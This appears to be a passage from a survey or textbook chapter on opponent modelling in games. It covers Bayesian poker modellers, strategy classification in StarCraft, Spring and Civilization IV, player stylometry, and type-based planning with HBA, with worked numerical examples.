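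In matches of at least 40,000 hands, Vexbot beat all six programs that Billings and colleagues tested it against. It won 2.98 small bets a hand from a program that always raises, while Sparbot, which plays an approximate equilibrium, won 1.35 from the same program. After several thousand hands of learning, Vexbot won only 0.052 a hand against Sparbot, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A later version won 0.145 a hand. Vexbot also beat three intermediate human players and lost narrowly to an expert, but those matches were too short to be conclusive.

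Schauenberg tested how long such counts take to become accurate without grouping. He used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. His program took 200,000 hands to settle on a best response to an opponent who always calls, and 1,825,000 hands against one who always raises. In all three matches of full Texas hold'em, with grouping, it was losing to a version of Sparbot after 5,000 hands but ahead after 500,000.

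### Weighing whole strategies

With Bayes' rule, a modeller can learn from folds without deciding which card the opponent held each time. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) starts with a probability distribution over complete opponent strategies. After each hand, the distribution is updated according to how probable the observed play would have been under each strategy. The method assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed and the deck is fair.

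Let β be a possible opponent strategy, and let β(b | D, h) be the probability that it takes action b with private cards D after the public history h. If the hand reaches a showdown, the modeller knows D, and the likelihood is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions:

P(hand | β) ∝ ∏ β(bᵢ | D, hᵢ).

If someone folds, the modeller adds up this product over every set of cards D′ that the opponent could have held:

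P(hand | β) ∝ Σ_D′ ∏ β(bᵢ | D′, hᵢ).

The product is inside the sum because the opponent holds the same cards for all of their actions in that hand. The modeller's own action probabilities can be left out because they are the same for every β. The posterior probability of β is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihoods of all the hands, then rescaled.

In the three-card game, an opponent might call with every king and half its queens, call 75% of the time whatever its card, or always call. A single fold rules out the third strategy but does not distinguish the first two, because both fold a quarter of the time overall. Showdowns do distinguish them. Each king shown multiplies the odds in favour of the first strategy over the second by 1/0.75, or 4/3, and each queen multiplies them by 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. After the 50 kings and 25 queens in the table, the first strategy is about 70 times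 as likely as the second, if the two were equally likely at the start.

The prior depends on the size of the game. In Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues used a separate Dirichlet distribution at each information set, with starting counts of 2 each for fold, call and raise. This treats the information sets as independent, so seeing the opponent raise with a king doesn't change the prediction of how it plays a queen. Separate distributions would be useless in Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states, because the same information set will almost never occur twice. For that game they used an expert's model with ten parameters, which lets one observation change the predictions for many situations. Five parameters describe how the opponent plays, including how strong a hand it needs to bet and how often it bluffs compared with equilibrium play. The other five describe how the opponent expects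 the modeller to play.

Southey and colleagues compare three ways of using the posterior:

- **Bayesian best response** maximises the expected payoff over the whole distribution.
- **Max a posteriori response** is a best response to the single most probable strategy.
- **Thompson's response** draws one strategy at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and plays a best response to it.

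These responses can lead to different moves. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the posterior gives "always rock" a probability of 0.4, "always scissors" 0.35 and "always paper" 0.25. The best reply to the most probable strategy is paper, which has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. The Bayesian best response is rock, with an expected payoff of 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. Thompson's response plays paper, rock or scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, for an expected payoff of about 0.02. This is the lowest of the three for this round, but varying the moves can reveal parts of the opponent's strategy that repeating a single reply would never test.

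The posterior over all strategies requires too much computation, so Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 strategies from the prior at the start of each match and weighted only those. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) extends the sampling to several opponents by weighting every combination of sampled strategies. Two opponents with 1,000 samples each would give a million combinations.

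In Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands for each pairing. Against opponents drawn from the prior, all three Bayesian players won more than either an exact equilibrium strategy or a version of Vexbot. This was the most favourable test for them, since the prior was correct by construction. Against the equilibrium strategy, where no player can do better than break even on average, Vexbot did slightly worse than the Bayesian players. It could conclude from its counts that the opponent always had a winning hand, and so it folded. Because it folded, it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

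The three responses performed similarly in these matches because one of the 1,000 sampled strategies dominated the posterior within 20 hands. This happened so quickly partly because the sample was small, and the dominant strategy may still be some distance from the opponent's true one. Ganzfried later set out to fix this failure to converge on the true strategy. In Texas hold'em, Southey and colleagues tested only Thompson's response, over 280 matches of 200 hands. It won about as much as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. The expert prior therefore added little in 200 hands, even against opponents drawn from it.

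### An exact solution for one hidden card

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) shows how to calculate the Bayesian best response exactly in a simpler kind of game. The opponent receives one private card and takes one public action, and then the modeller replies. The modeller never sees the card, and the prior is a Dirichlet distribution for each possible card.

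In their example, the opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability, then bets either $10 (big) or $1 (small). The modeller always has a queen and can call or fold. Suppose the prior counts are 10 big and 3 small bets with the king, and 4 big and 9 small bets with the jack. The estimated probability of a big bet with the jack is therefore 4/13, or 0.308. The opponent now makes a big bet.

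Given the prior, the chance that this bet came from a jack is 4/14. If it did, the new estimate for the jack should be 5/14. If it came from a king, the estimate should stay at 4/13. The posterior mean is therefore

4/14 × 5/14 + 10/14 × 4/13 = 0.322.

This change is smaller than the rise to 5/14, or 0.357, that seeing the jack would cause. Ganzfried and Sun warn against the shortcut of adding 4/13 to the jack's count of big bets and 1 to its total. The estimate would stay at 4/13, so the modeller would learn nothing.

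After many hands, the calculation has to sum over every way of dividing the observed bets between the two cards. With two cards and two bet sizes, 201 observations took only 19 milliseconds, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of private states and actions. The program also ran into numerical errors, and 29% of trials gave no valid answer when the number of observations of each bet size varied randomly up to 200.

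Ganzfried and Sun compared their method with the three sampled responses from *Bayes' Bluff*, using 1,000 samples and starting counts of 2 throughout. The table shows average winnings in dollars per hand.

| Method | No observations | 10 observations | 25 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian best response | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Bayesian best response | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
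| Max a posteriori response | −0.165 | −0.203 | −0.266 |
| Thompson's response | −0.210 | −0.222 | −0.300 |
| Equilibrium | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The exact method beats equilibrium play but never improves with experience, because this prior treats the king and the jack identically. However many big bets the modeller sees, it has no evidence about which card they come from, so it always estimates an even chance of winning and calls. The sampled methods get worse because chance differences between the samples look like information about the cards. With only 10 samples, even the sampled Bayesian best response lost 0.313 a hand after 100 observations. The modeller has to see some of the cards to gain more than the prior allows in this game.

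### Starting from equilibrium

If the cards are missing, the modeller can instead assume that the opponent chooses its hands roughly as a competent player would. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) uses this idea in the poker program mentioned earlier, deviation-based best response (DBBR). DBBR needs only an approximate equilibrium strategy computed in advance, not an expert prior or records of earlier games.

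1. **Play the equilibrium and count.** For the first 1,000 hands, DBBR plays an equilibrium strategy and records the opponent's actions after each public history. These counts need no private cards.

2. **Estimate the action frequencies.** DBBR adds five imaginary observations at each public history, divided according to the equilibrium. If the equilibrium raises with probability p, and the opponent has raised c times in n opportunities, the estimate is (5p + c)/(5 + n). With p = 0.5 and 6 raises in 20 opportunities, this gives 8.5/25 = 0.34. Where DBBR has no observations, it uses the equilibrium frequency.

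3. **Estimate which cards the opponent holds.** DBBR groups similar hands into buckets. It multiplies the chance of being dealt each bucket by the probability, under the model so far, that the opponent would have played this way with it. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Because it works through the game from the first decision onwards, the earlier parts of the model are ready when it needs them.

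4. **Shift the equilibrium to match.** Suppose there are ten equally likely buckets and the equilibrium raises with the best five. To bring the raising frequency down to 0.34, DBBR removes the weakest raising hands first. The model then raises with the best three buckets and 40% of the time with the fourth.

5. **Compute a best response.** DBBR plays a best response to the finished model and updates both every 50 hands. Restricted Nash and data-biased responses are more cautious alternatives for this step.

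Step 4 fills in the information hidden by folds. Many strategies raise 34% of the time, including one that ignores its cards. DBBR assumes that an opponent who raises less often than the equilibrium is more selective about which hands to raise. This is a cautious guess because it presumes sensible play, but DBBR does not check it against the cards revealed at showdowns.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested DBBR in limit Texas hold'em against four simple programs and three entrants from the 2008 and 2009 AAAI computer poker competitions. They chose entrants that had done badly because they expected opponent modelling to help most against weak players. The programs played 3,000 hands per match, then replayed them with positions swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The table shows the small bets won per hand by DBBR and by GS5, the equilibrium program that DBBR uses for the first 1,000 hands.

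| Opponent | GS5 | DBBR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.854 | 1.769 |
| Always folds | 0.646 | 0.719 |
| Always calls | 0.582 | 0.930 |
| Always raises | 0.791 | 1.391 |
| GUS2 (2008) | 0.636 | 0.807 |
| Dr. Sahbak (2008) | 0.665 | 1.156 |
| Tommybot (2009) | 0.552 | 1.054 |

DBBR won more than the equilibrium player GS5 against every opponent. Because DBBR plays exactly like GS5 for the first third of each match, its averages understate how much it gains once it starts to exploit. Against Dr. Sahbak, it averaged 1.156 a hand overall, which implies roughly 1.40 a hand over the remaining 2,000 hands, about twice GS5's rate.

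Ganzfried and Sandholm tried two other versions of step 4, which find the strategy closest to the equilibrium by standard measures of distance. Both did better than the weight-shifting version against the random player, winning 2.16 and 2.29 a hand. This makes sense, because a random player's raises have nothing to do with the strength of its cards. The weight-shifting version did better against GUS2 and matched or beat the others against Dr. Sahbak.

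Against GUS2 and the program that always raises, DBBR's win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began to exploit them at hand 1,000. Ganzfried and Sandholm trace the problem to situations that equilibrium play rarely reaches. In hand 1,006 against the program that always raises, DBBR held very weak cards after the last card was dealt. It had observed that its opponent reached this point with many weak hands, but hardly ever how the opponent responded to repeated raises there. Its model therefore defaulted to the equilibrium strategy, which would fold those weak hands. DBBR raised as a bluff, the opponent kept raising, and DBBR lost a large pot. Its win rate recovered as later hands supplied the missing observations.

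## Sorting opponents into known classes

Poker programs such as Vexbot and DBBR need hundreds or thousands of hands because they estimate how often the opponent takes each action in each situation. Many decisions require much less detail about the opponent. In a war game, a player who knows that the enemy is building aircraft should build anti-aircraft guns, whether six or nine planes are coming. An agent in an online market may only need to know that a seller is untrustworthy, because it can then trade with someone else.

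Opponent classification labels an opponent as a member of a known class. The hard part of the learning happens before play, so the modeller only has to see enough of the opponent to tell which class it belongs to.

### From recorded games to a prepared reply

Suppose the designer of a rock-paper-scissors modeller expects it to meet only rock-leaning players and copiers. The designer collects labelled recordings of matches with both kinds and describes each match by a few numbers, called features. One useful feature is how often the player repeated the other side's previous move. Against someone who mixes evenly, a rock-leaning player does this in a third of rounds and a copier in 80%. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that separates the two labels, such as "call the opponent a copier if it has repeated at least 12 of the last 20 moves". The designer also prepares a reply for each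 label. Against a rock-leaning player the modeller always plays paper, and against a copier it plays whatever beats its own last move.

In a new match, the modeller mixes evenly until it has 20 observations, then applies the rule and switches to the prepared reply. The rule mislabels only about 1% of players of either kind. Twenty rounds are too few to estimate anyone's move probabilities well, but enough to choose between two known possibilities. The method is this fast because it assumes that no other kind of player exists. It would therefore also label someone who leans towards scissors "rock-leaning", and that player would then win an average of 0.25 a round against paper.

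### Predicting strategies in StarCraft

StarCraft is a science fiction war game in which players control one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and build bases and armies in real time. Some buildings unlock others, so the order in which a player builds them shows what kind of army the player is preparing. Weber and Mateas (2009), in *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction*, collected 5,493 replays of one-on-one games by professionals and top-ranked amateurs.

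Each player's side of a game was represented as a list of times showing when the player first produced each unit, building or upgrade, with 0 for anything not yet produced. A Protoss player has 56 such features. The strategy labels came from rules based on expert play, with six strategies for each race. For example, a Protoss player whose first advanced building is a Stargate is labelled "fast air". Games that fit none of the rules are labelled "unknown".

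Weber and Mateas compared four learning algorithms:

- a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the features;
- k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar recorded games;
- NNge, which also works by similarity but merges recorded games into more general examples;
- boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, each correcting the errors of those before it.

To test predictions partway through a game, every feature with a later time was set to 0. At five minutes, NNge did best, with an overall precision (the share of its labels that were right) of 69%. At ten minutes, boosting did best, with 91%. A competing method that recorded the order of construction but not the times reached only 56% at five minutes and 58% at ten, so the timing carries information.

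These figures depend on how varied the strategies are. In games between two Zerg players, over 70% used the same strategy, so NNge's 83% at five minutes is less impressive than it sounds. The results for Protoss players are more informative:

| Protoss player's opponent | Share of most common label | NNge at 5 minutes | Boosting at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| Terran | 32% | 68% | 94% |
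| Zerg | 46% | 63% | 87% |

The early figures matter more than the late ones. The labels are defined by what the player builds, so applying the labelling rules will always give the right answer eventually, but by then the strategy is already under way. For the first eight minutes, the learned classifiers did better than the rules, because earlier timings help predict the next building.

A replay shows everything, but a player in a live game sees only what their own units can see. Weber and Mateas simulated late scouting by adding random errors to the times, and missing scouting by setting some features to 0. K-nearest neighbours was the most robust to the timing errors. As more features went missing, the precision of all the learned classifiers fell gradually.

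They also predicted when a player would build something, which is regression rather than classification. Their best method predicted when a Zerg player facing a Terran would build a lair, the building that unlocks the next level of units, with an average error of 33 seconds. The error was about three and a half minutes for an upgrade that makes small Zerg units faster. Players usually buy this upgrade in response to an aggressive opponent, but the features describe only the player's own construction.

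Once trained, the classifiers were fast enough to run every second during a game. The decision tree made 1,000 classifications in 6 milliseconds. Weber and Mateas had not yet connected the classifiers to a program that plays StarCraft, which they left for future work. Their results therefore show that early prediction is possible, but they don't show whether it helps a program win games.

### Where the labels come from

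Expert rules produce labels that people understand and often already know how to counter. But the rules depend on the experts' labels covering the differences that matter. In games between two Protoss players, the rules labelled 22% of the StarCraft records "unknown", so the experts' labels missed a good deal of what even strong players did.

Clustering groups similar games without predefined classes. In k-means clustering, the designer chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each game to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its games, then repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Synnaeve and Bessière used k-means and expectation-maximisation to classify openings in the same StarCraft replays, according to Albrecht and Stone. *Predicting Player Strategies in Real Time Strategy Games* (2010) used another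 clustering method on StarCraft replays to avoid relying on expert knowledge.

Clustering still requires judgement. It assumes that games close together in the chosen features call for similar replies. An algorithm might separate fast and slow builders of the same army, though one defence works against both, or group two different armies together because their early timings match. Someone has to examine each group and find a good reply to it.

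Researchers can also get labels by programming computer players to follow known styles. They can then generate as many correctly labelled games as they want, but they have to assume that future opponents will play like those programs.

### Play style in Spring

*Opponent modeling in real-time strategy games* (Schadd, Bakkes and Spronck, 2007) classifies opponents at two levels in Spring, a free war game similar to StarCraft. The top level separates aggressive players from defensive ones. The bottom level divides aggressive players by what they attack with (robots, tanks, aircraft or ships) and defensive players by what they are working towards (a super weapon, advanced technology or a wall of defensive towers, called a bunker). The top level is useful by itself, because a player facing an aggressive opponent has reason to strengthen their base, whatever units are coming.

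In *Hierarchical Opponent Models for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Schadd, 2007), a thesis on the same approach, the top level of the model uses one feature, the share of game time that the opponent spends attacking. The program can't see most enemy movements, so it infers an attack whenever it loses more than 10% of its units within 30 seconds. This rough measure misses attacks that the program repels easily and counts the program's own failed attacks as the enemy's.

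In 50 matches against an aggressive program, average confidence in the correct label rose sharply after about seven minutes and settled near 85%. In 50 matches against a defensive one, it settled at 96% to 97%. For the first few minutes, the classifier labels every opponent defensive, because none has had time to attack.

At the bottom level, the program updates its confidence after every attack and every scouting trip. Let ψ₀ be the share of the latest evidence that points to a given strategy, ψ₁ the share in the event before that, and so on. With Schadd's settings, the confidence in that strategy is

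0.8 × (ψ₀ + 0.2 ψ₁ + 0.04 ψ₂ + …).

The evidence is the visible units and buildings, which Schadd weighted by experiment. A super weapon counts 100 towards the super-weapon strategy, while an ordinary tower counts 1 towards the bunker strategy. If a scout sees one super weapon and 20 towers, the super-weapon strategy's share of the total weight is 100/120, or 83%.

The latest event carries 80% of the total weight, which lets the program detect a change of plan quickly but also lets one bad scouting trip badly distort its estimate. Suppose several scouts have seen only a super weapon, so confidence in it is close to 1. If the next scout dies at the outer defences after seeing only towers, the weapon is still there, but confidence in it drops to 0.2.

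Something like this happened in Schadd's tests, which used ten matches for each strategy. Confidence in the correct label approached 90% for robot and tank attacks. Against players working towards advanced technology, the program favoured "bunker" for most of the match, because scouts couldn't get past the towers and the buildings that would have revealed the strategy appeared late. Confidence in "super weapon" began to rise only after about 25 minutes, and fell again after 40 when scouts saw mainly towers. Schadd points out that a correct label at the end of a match is useless, because it leaves no time to prepare a reply.

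Schadd and colleagues conclude that the approach can classify strategies in Spring. The thesis supports this for aggressive players and the bunker strategy, but not for the two defensive plans that a player would most want to discover early.

### Choosing a plan in robot soccer

Simulated robot soccer gives the modeller more to watch, since the players are in view much of the time, but thousands of positions have to be reduced to a manageable description. Riley and Veloso (2000), in *Behavior Acquisition and Classification*, grouped past observations of teams into behaviour classes. Their program assigns the current opponent to one of these classes and uses the strategy that works best against that class. It divides the field into a grid and uses counts of events such as passes, dribbles and player positions in each area as features. *On Behavior Classification in Adversarial Environments*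 (2000) describes how the program takes these features from limited windows of time so that the team can respond to recent play.

For example, suppose one class makes 60% of its passes on the left, 20% in the centre and 20% on the right, and another class has the left and right percentages swapped. If the current opponent makes six of ten passes on the left, three in the centre and one on the right, it clearly resembles the first class, and the team can move a defender to the left without having to predict any particular pass.

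In later work, Riley and Veloso (2002) gave this task to a coach, a separate program that advises the players. The coach compares the opponents' movements with several models, prepared before the match, of where opponents are likely to move. When the ball goes out of play, it uses the short break to plan a set play against the model that fits best. Its response to each class is therefore not fixed in advance.

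### When an unreliable label is worth using

A label can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Suppose a modeller meets 100 rock-paper-scissors players, of whom 60 lean towards rock and 40 towards scissors, each playing their favourite move half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. A classifier labels 75% of each group correctly. A table of true classes against assigned labels is called a confusion matrix:

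| True class | Labelled rock-leaning | Labelled scissors-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-leaning | 45 | 15 |
| Scissors-leaning | 10 | 30 |

The modeller plays paper against players labelled rock-leaning and rock against the rest. Paper earns 0.25 a round if the label is right and loses 0.25 if it is wrong. Rock earns 0.25 if the label is right and breaks even if it is wrong. The average over all 100 players is

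(45 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.25 + 15 × 0) / 100 = 0.16 a round.

Perfect labels would earn 0.25, playing rock against everyone would earn 0.10, and equilibrium play would earn nothing. The classifier is therefore well worth using, even though it mislabels a quarter of the players.

Now suppose only 20 of the 100 players lean towards rock and the other 80 towards scissors. The classifier is still right 75% of the time for each group, so it labels 15 rock-leaning players and 20 scissors-leaning players as "rock-leaning". Playing paper against these 35 players loses money on average. Following the labels earns 0.14 a round overall, less than the 0.20 earned by always playing rock.

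Paper is a better reply than rock only if more than two thirds of the players labelled rock-leaning are labelled correctly. That share was 82% in the original population and is 43% in the new one. The choice of reply therefore depends on the payoffs and how common each class is, as well as the classifier's accuracy.

### Civilization IV and unfamiliar opponents

In the second population, always guessing "scissors-leaning" would be right 80% of the time, more often than the classifier. In *Player Modeling in Civilization IV*, Spronck and den Teuling (2010) call the score of such a guess the frequency baseline, and consider a model useful only if it beats that baseline.

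Civilization IV is a strategy game in which each player leads a civilisation for up to 460 turns. Its computer-controlled leaders have numerical preferences set by the game's developers. Spronck and den Teuling tried to infer seven of these preferences from play: aggression, culture, gold, growth, military, religion and science. They had six leaders play one another, with 40 games per leader, and recorded the position after every turn. They discarded the first 100 turns of each game, when all leaders play much alike, which left almost 55,000 observations.

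Each observation included 25 basic features, such as the number of cities, and over 100 comparisons with the opponent or with earlier turns. Spronck and den Teuling trained a separate support vector machine for each preference. This type of classifier is trained to find the boundary that separates classes by the widest margin.

In new games between the same six leaders, the classifiers beat the baseline substantially on five preferences and slightly on growth and science. In games between six other leaders, they scored below the baseline on all seven.

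To find out why, Spronck and den Teuling trained another classifier to name the leader. It often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, both of whom favour culture, and took Napoleon for Alexander, who is also aggressive and military-minded. It mostly labelled Washington, one of the new leaders, as Mansa Musa. Both play peacefully and concentrate on their economies, but Mansa Musa's settings are 5 for gold and 0 for military, and Washington's are the reverse. Leaders with similar styles can have very different preferences because the developers also wrote special code for individual leaders. Spronck and den Teuling conclude that a model of play style might carry over to new players better than a model of exact preferences.

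The classifiers had mixed results with human players. For an experienced player, they predicted the culture preference correctly 92% of the time, against a baseline of 51%, and the gold preference 81%, against 56%. For a novice, they did worse than the baseline on every preference. The experienced player had agreed to keep one focus throughout each game, as the computer leaders do. The tests covered only four games by one person and two by the other, and Spronck and den Teuling had to infer the "true" preferences from the players' comments.

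Classification assumes that the current opponent resembles the players in the training records. The new leaders violated this assumption, even though they were part of the same game and their preference values stayed within the range seen in training. Testing a classifier on new games by the players it was trained on cannot reveal this problem.

### Recognising individual players

A class can also be a single person. Weber and Mateas mention that professional StarCraft players study an opponent's replays before an important match. A program that recognised an anonymous opponent could also draw on that player's past games. Identifying people by how they make decisions is called behavioural stylometry, after the older practice of identifying authors by how they write.

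*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained a separate move-prediction model for each of 400 players. It identified a player by finding the model that best predicted their moves. With all the moves from 100 games, it named the right player 98.3% of the time. With only ten games and each side's first 15 moves removed, accuracy fell to 11%, still far above the 0.25% expected by chance. Using only the blunders from the 100 games, about 35% of all moves, raised accuracy slightly to 98.9%. Mistakes differ more between players than strong moves, which are often the same for everyone.

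A player's own model was typically only 4% to 5% more accurate than someone else's, so this method needs many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 50% of moves and a wrong one 46%. Over 4,000 moves, the right model makes about 160 more correct predictions, while chance typically shifts each total by about 32. Over 250 moves, the expected lead is 10 and chance typically shifts each total by about 8. With 400 candidates, some wrong model will therefore often come out ahead.

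Training a model for every player also takes a lot of computation. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses one neural network for all players. The network converts each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for games by the same player and less similar for games by different players. The program averages the lists from each player's games and identifies an unknown player by finding the candidate with the most similar average. With 100 games from the unknown player and 100 from each candidate, it was right 98% of the time among thousands of candidates. Adding a candidate requires no further training. The method also worked on grandmasters, even though the network was trained on amateurs.

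Part of this success comes from memorised openings. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), which builds similar fingerprints for chess and the car-soccer game Rocket League, notes that accuracy drops without the opening moves. It adds that most chess work treats a player's style as fixed, though style may vary with the opponent, the opening or the stage of the game. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, players with different styles differ in the long-run averages of a suitable set of features. But its result on how quickly a sample of games approaches those averages assumes that the games are drawn independently from one unchanging style.

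Recognising a style and predicting moves are different tests of a model. Always predicting rock is right half the time against the rock-leaning player, and no other prediction does better, but someone who always chose rock would play very differently from this player. Sogliuzzo and Rautureau (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, similarly criticise move accuracy as a measure of how well a program imitates a chess champion. Their alternative compares the whole distribution of moves and can tell individual champions apart. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) uses stylometry to check whether chess models trained to imitate particular grandmasters have picked up their styles.

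Other recent work tries to catch people using someone else's account. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (2026) tests whether two samples of play in the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 come from the same person. Given one matching pair and one non-matching pair, its classifier ranks the matching pair higher 92% of the time in one dataset and 96% in the other. The strongest clue is how players aim. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) uses only the game server's match logs to look for account misuse, because collecting mouse and keyboard data from players' computers is often impractical. *PlayerEmbed* (2026) works from players' raw inputs in a cooperative platform game and, like the chess method, picks the closest average fingerprint.

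The features that identify a player aren't necessarily the ones that help to beat them. A distinctive way of moving the crosshair may reveal who is playing but not where they will attack, so the modeller still needs records of that person's earlier games to prepare a reply. Identification also works only if the person is already on file. McIlroy-Young and colleagues guaranteed this in their tests by including every player to be identified among the candidates. Outside such tests, a program that always picks the closest match will mistake a newcomer for a known player, and the modeller will prepare for the wrong person.

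## Type-based reasoning over a list of possible strategies

A type is a complete strategy, so it can predict particular moves, which a label such as "aggressive" cannot. The modeller plans against the whole list of types, weighted by how likely each one is, whereas a single label leaves out how likely the other labels were.

### From Harsanyi's types to a list of programs

The term "type" comes from John Harsanyi, who in 1967 studied games in which players lack information about each other. In an auction, for example, bidders don't know what a painting is worth to their rivals. Harsanyi gave each player a type, which determines the player's payoffs and strategy. Chance assigns the types, and each player learns only its own. If all the players know which types are possible and how likely each one is, game theorists can treat the random assignment as the game's first move and work out the equilibria.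 According to Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, the approach was controversial at the time because it requires players to know the true distribution of types in advance.

A program playing an unfamiliar opponent doesn't know the distribution of opponent types, so AI researchers kept the types and dropped the assumption that players share knowledge of this distribution. The designer lists guesses about how the opponent might behave, without assuming that the opponent also reasons about types or that play will reach an equilibrium. Each guess is itself a program that takes the history of play and returns action probabilities. It may also learn during the match, as fictitious play does.

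Much of this research concerns partners, as in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never coordinated with. A robot that replaces a broken teammate, for example, can't count the others' moves over thousands of rounds to learn how they behave. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models as such partners, traces the problem to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010.

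The strongest argument for type-based reasoning is that it can adapt within a few moves, because the modeller only has to find out which strategy on the list it is facing. A type also predicts play in situations that have never come up. If the list includes the strategy from the earlier example, which plays rock until the modeller has played scissors twice and paper from then on, the modeller can predict the switch and decide whether to trigger it. A modeller that relies on counts can learn about the switch only by observing it.

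### Three types in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the list contains the rock-leaning player, the copier and a uniform player, who chooses each move with probability 1/3. The modeller starts by giving each player on the list a probability of 1/3. The opponent then plays paper, scissors and rock, each time repeating the modeller's previous move.

Bayes' rule applies here as it did to whole poker strategies, with P(θ) as the prior probability of type θ:

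Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × π(b₁ | H₁, θ) × π(b₂ | H₂, θ) × π(b₃ | H₃, θ).

Here b₁ to b₃ are the opponent's moves, and π(b | H, θ) is the probability that type θ plays b after history H. The products are:

- uniform: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037
- rock-leaning: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.031
- copier: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The copier's share of the total is 0.512/0.580, or 0.88. The table shows how the probabilities change after each move.

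| Opponent's move | Uniform | Rock-leaning | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Paper | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Scissors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Rock | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

To predict the next move, the modeller averages the three types' predictions using these weights. If its last move was paper, it predicts paper with probability 0.74, rock with 0.14 and scissors with 0.12. Scissors is therefore the best reply, with an expected score of 0.60. The model that counted the copier's replies separately for each of the modeller's moves needed 60 rounds to reach a probability of 0.74 for paper, and after these three rounds it would give only 0.5. Type-based reasoning is faster here because the designer supplied the copying rule and its 80% rate in advance.

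### Planning with Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

The best reply to an opponent's next move may not be the best choice for the whole match, because the opponent may react to what the modeller does. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents an algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), that combines beliefs over types with planning. "Bellman" refers to Richard Bellman's principle that the value of an action is its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation.

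They describe the interaction as a stochastic Bayesian game, which adds states to Harsanyi's model. In soccer, a state would include the positions of the players and the ball. Each round has three steps:

1. Chance draws a type for each player, and each player learns only its own. The draw may give the same types in every round.
2. Each player chooses an action, using the probabilities that its type assigns after the history so far.
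3. Each player receives a payoff, and the game moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions.

The game continues until it reaches a terminal state, if it has one. The modeller knows everything about the game except the other players' true types and the probability distribution they are drawn from. HBA replaces the true types with the designer's list and the distribution with the posterior.

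With one other player, the expected value of the modeller's action a after history H is

E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_b π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b | H).

The sums run over the types θ and the other player's possible actions b. Q is the long-term value of the pair of actions:

Q(a, b | H) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, b, s′) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max_a′ E(a′ | H, a, b, s′)].

T is the probability that the game moves from the current state s to s′, and u is the modeller's immediate payoff. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later payoffs. The last term is the value of the modeller's best action in the next round, so each equation depends on the other, and expanding them produces a tree of possible futures.

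The posterior in this tree depends on the imagined history, so the modeller accounts for what it would learn from each action. This matters, for example, in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose both players have cooperated so far and ten rounds remain. The modeller gives a probability of 1/4 to a type that always cooperates and 3/4 to tit-for-tat, which repeats the modeller's previous move. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points against either type but never reveals which one it is. Instead, the modeller could defect once, cooperate in the next round and watch what the opponent does. Against the type that always cooperates, it earns 5, then 3, then 5 in each of the other eight rounds, because it now knows that defecting is safe. That makes 48. Against tit-for-tat,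 it earns 5, then 0, then 3 in each of the other eight rounds, which makes 29. The average is

1/4 × 48 + 3/4 × 29 = 33.75,

so the test is worth more than it costs.

If a trigger player replaces tit-for-tat, a single defection by the modeller makes that player defect forever. A modeller that defects in the first of the ten rounds can earn at most 50 against the first type and 14 against the trigger player, for an average of 23, so it should keep cooperating. An agent that explored by occasionally choosing a random action would ignore this danger. Albrecht and Stone attribute this objection to Carmel and Markovitch.

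Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original equations kept the posterior over opponent types fixed during planning. The version in *Belief and Truth* updates it along each hypothetical path, so the planner can account for the value of learning about the opponent. The estimate of that value is reliable only if the opponent's true type is on the list.

Planning far ahead is expensive. In rock-paper-scissors, looking just five rounds ahead produces 59,049 paths. Larger applications sample paths instead of listing them all.

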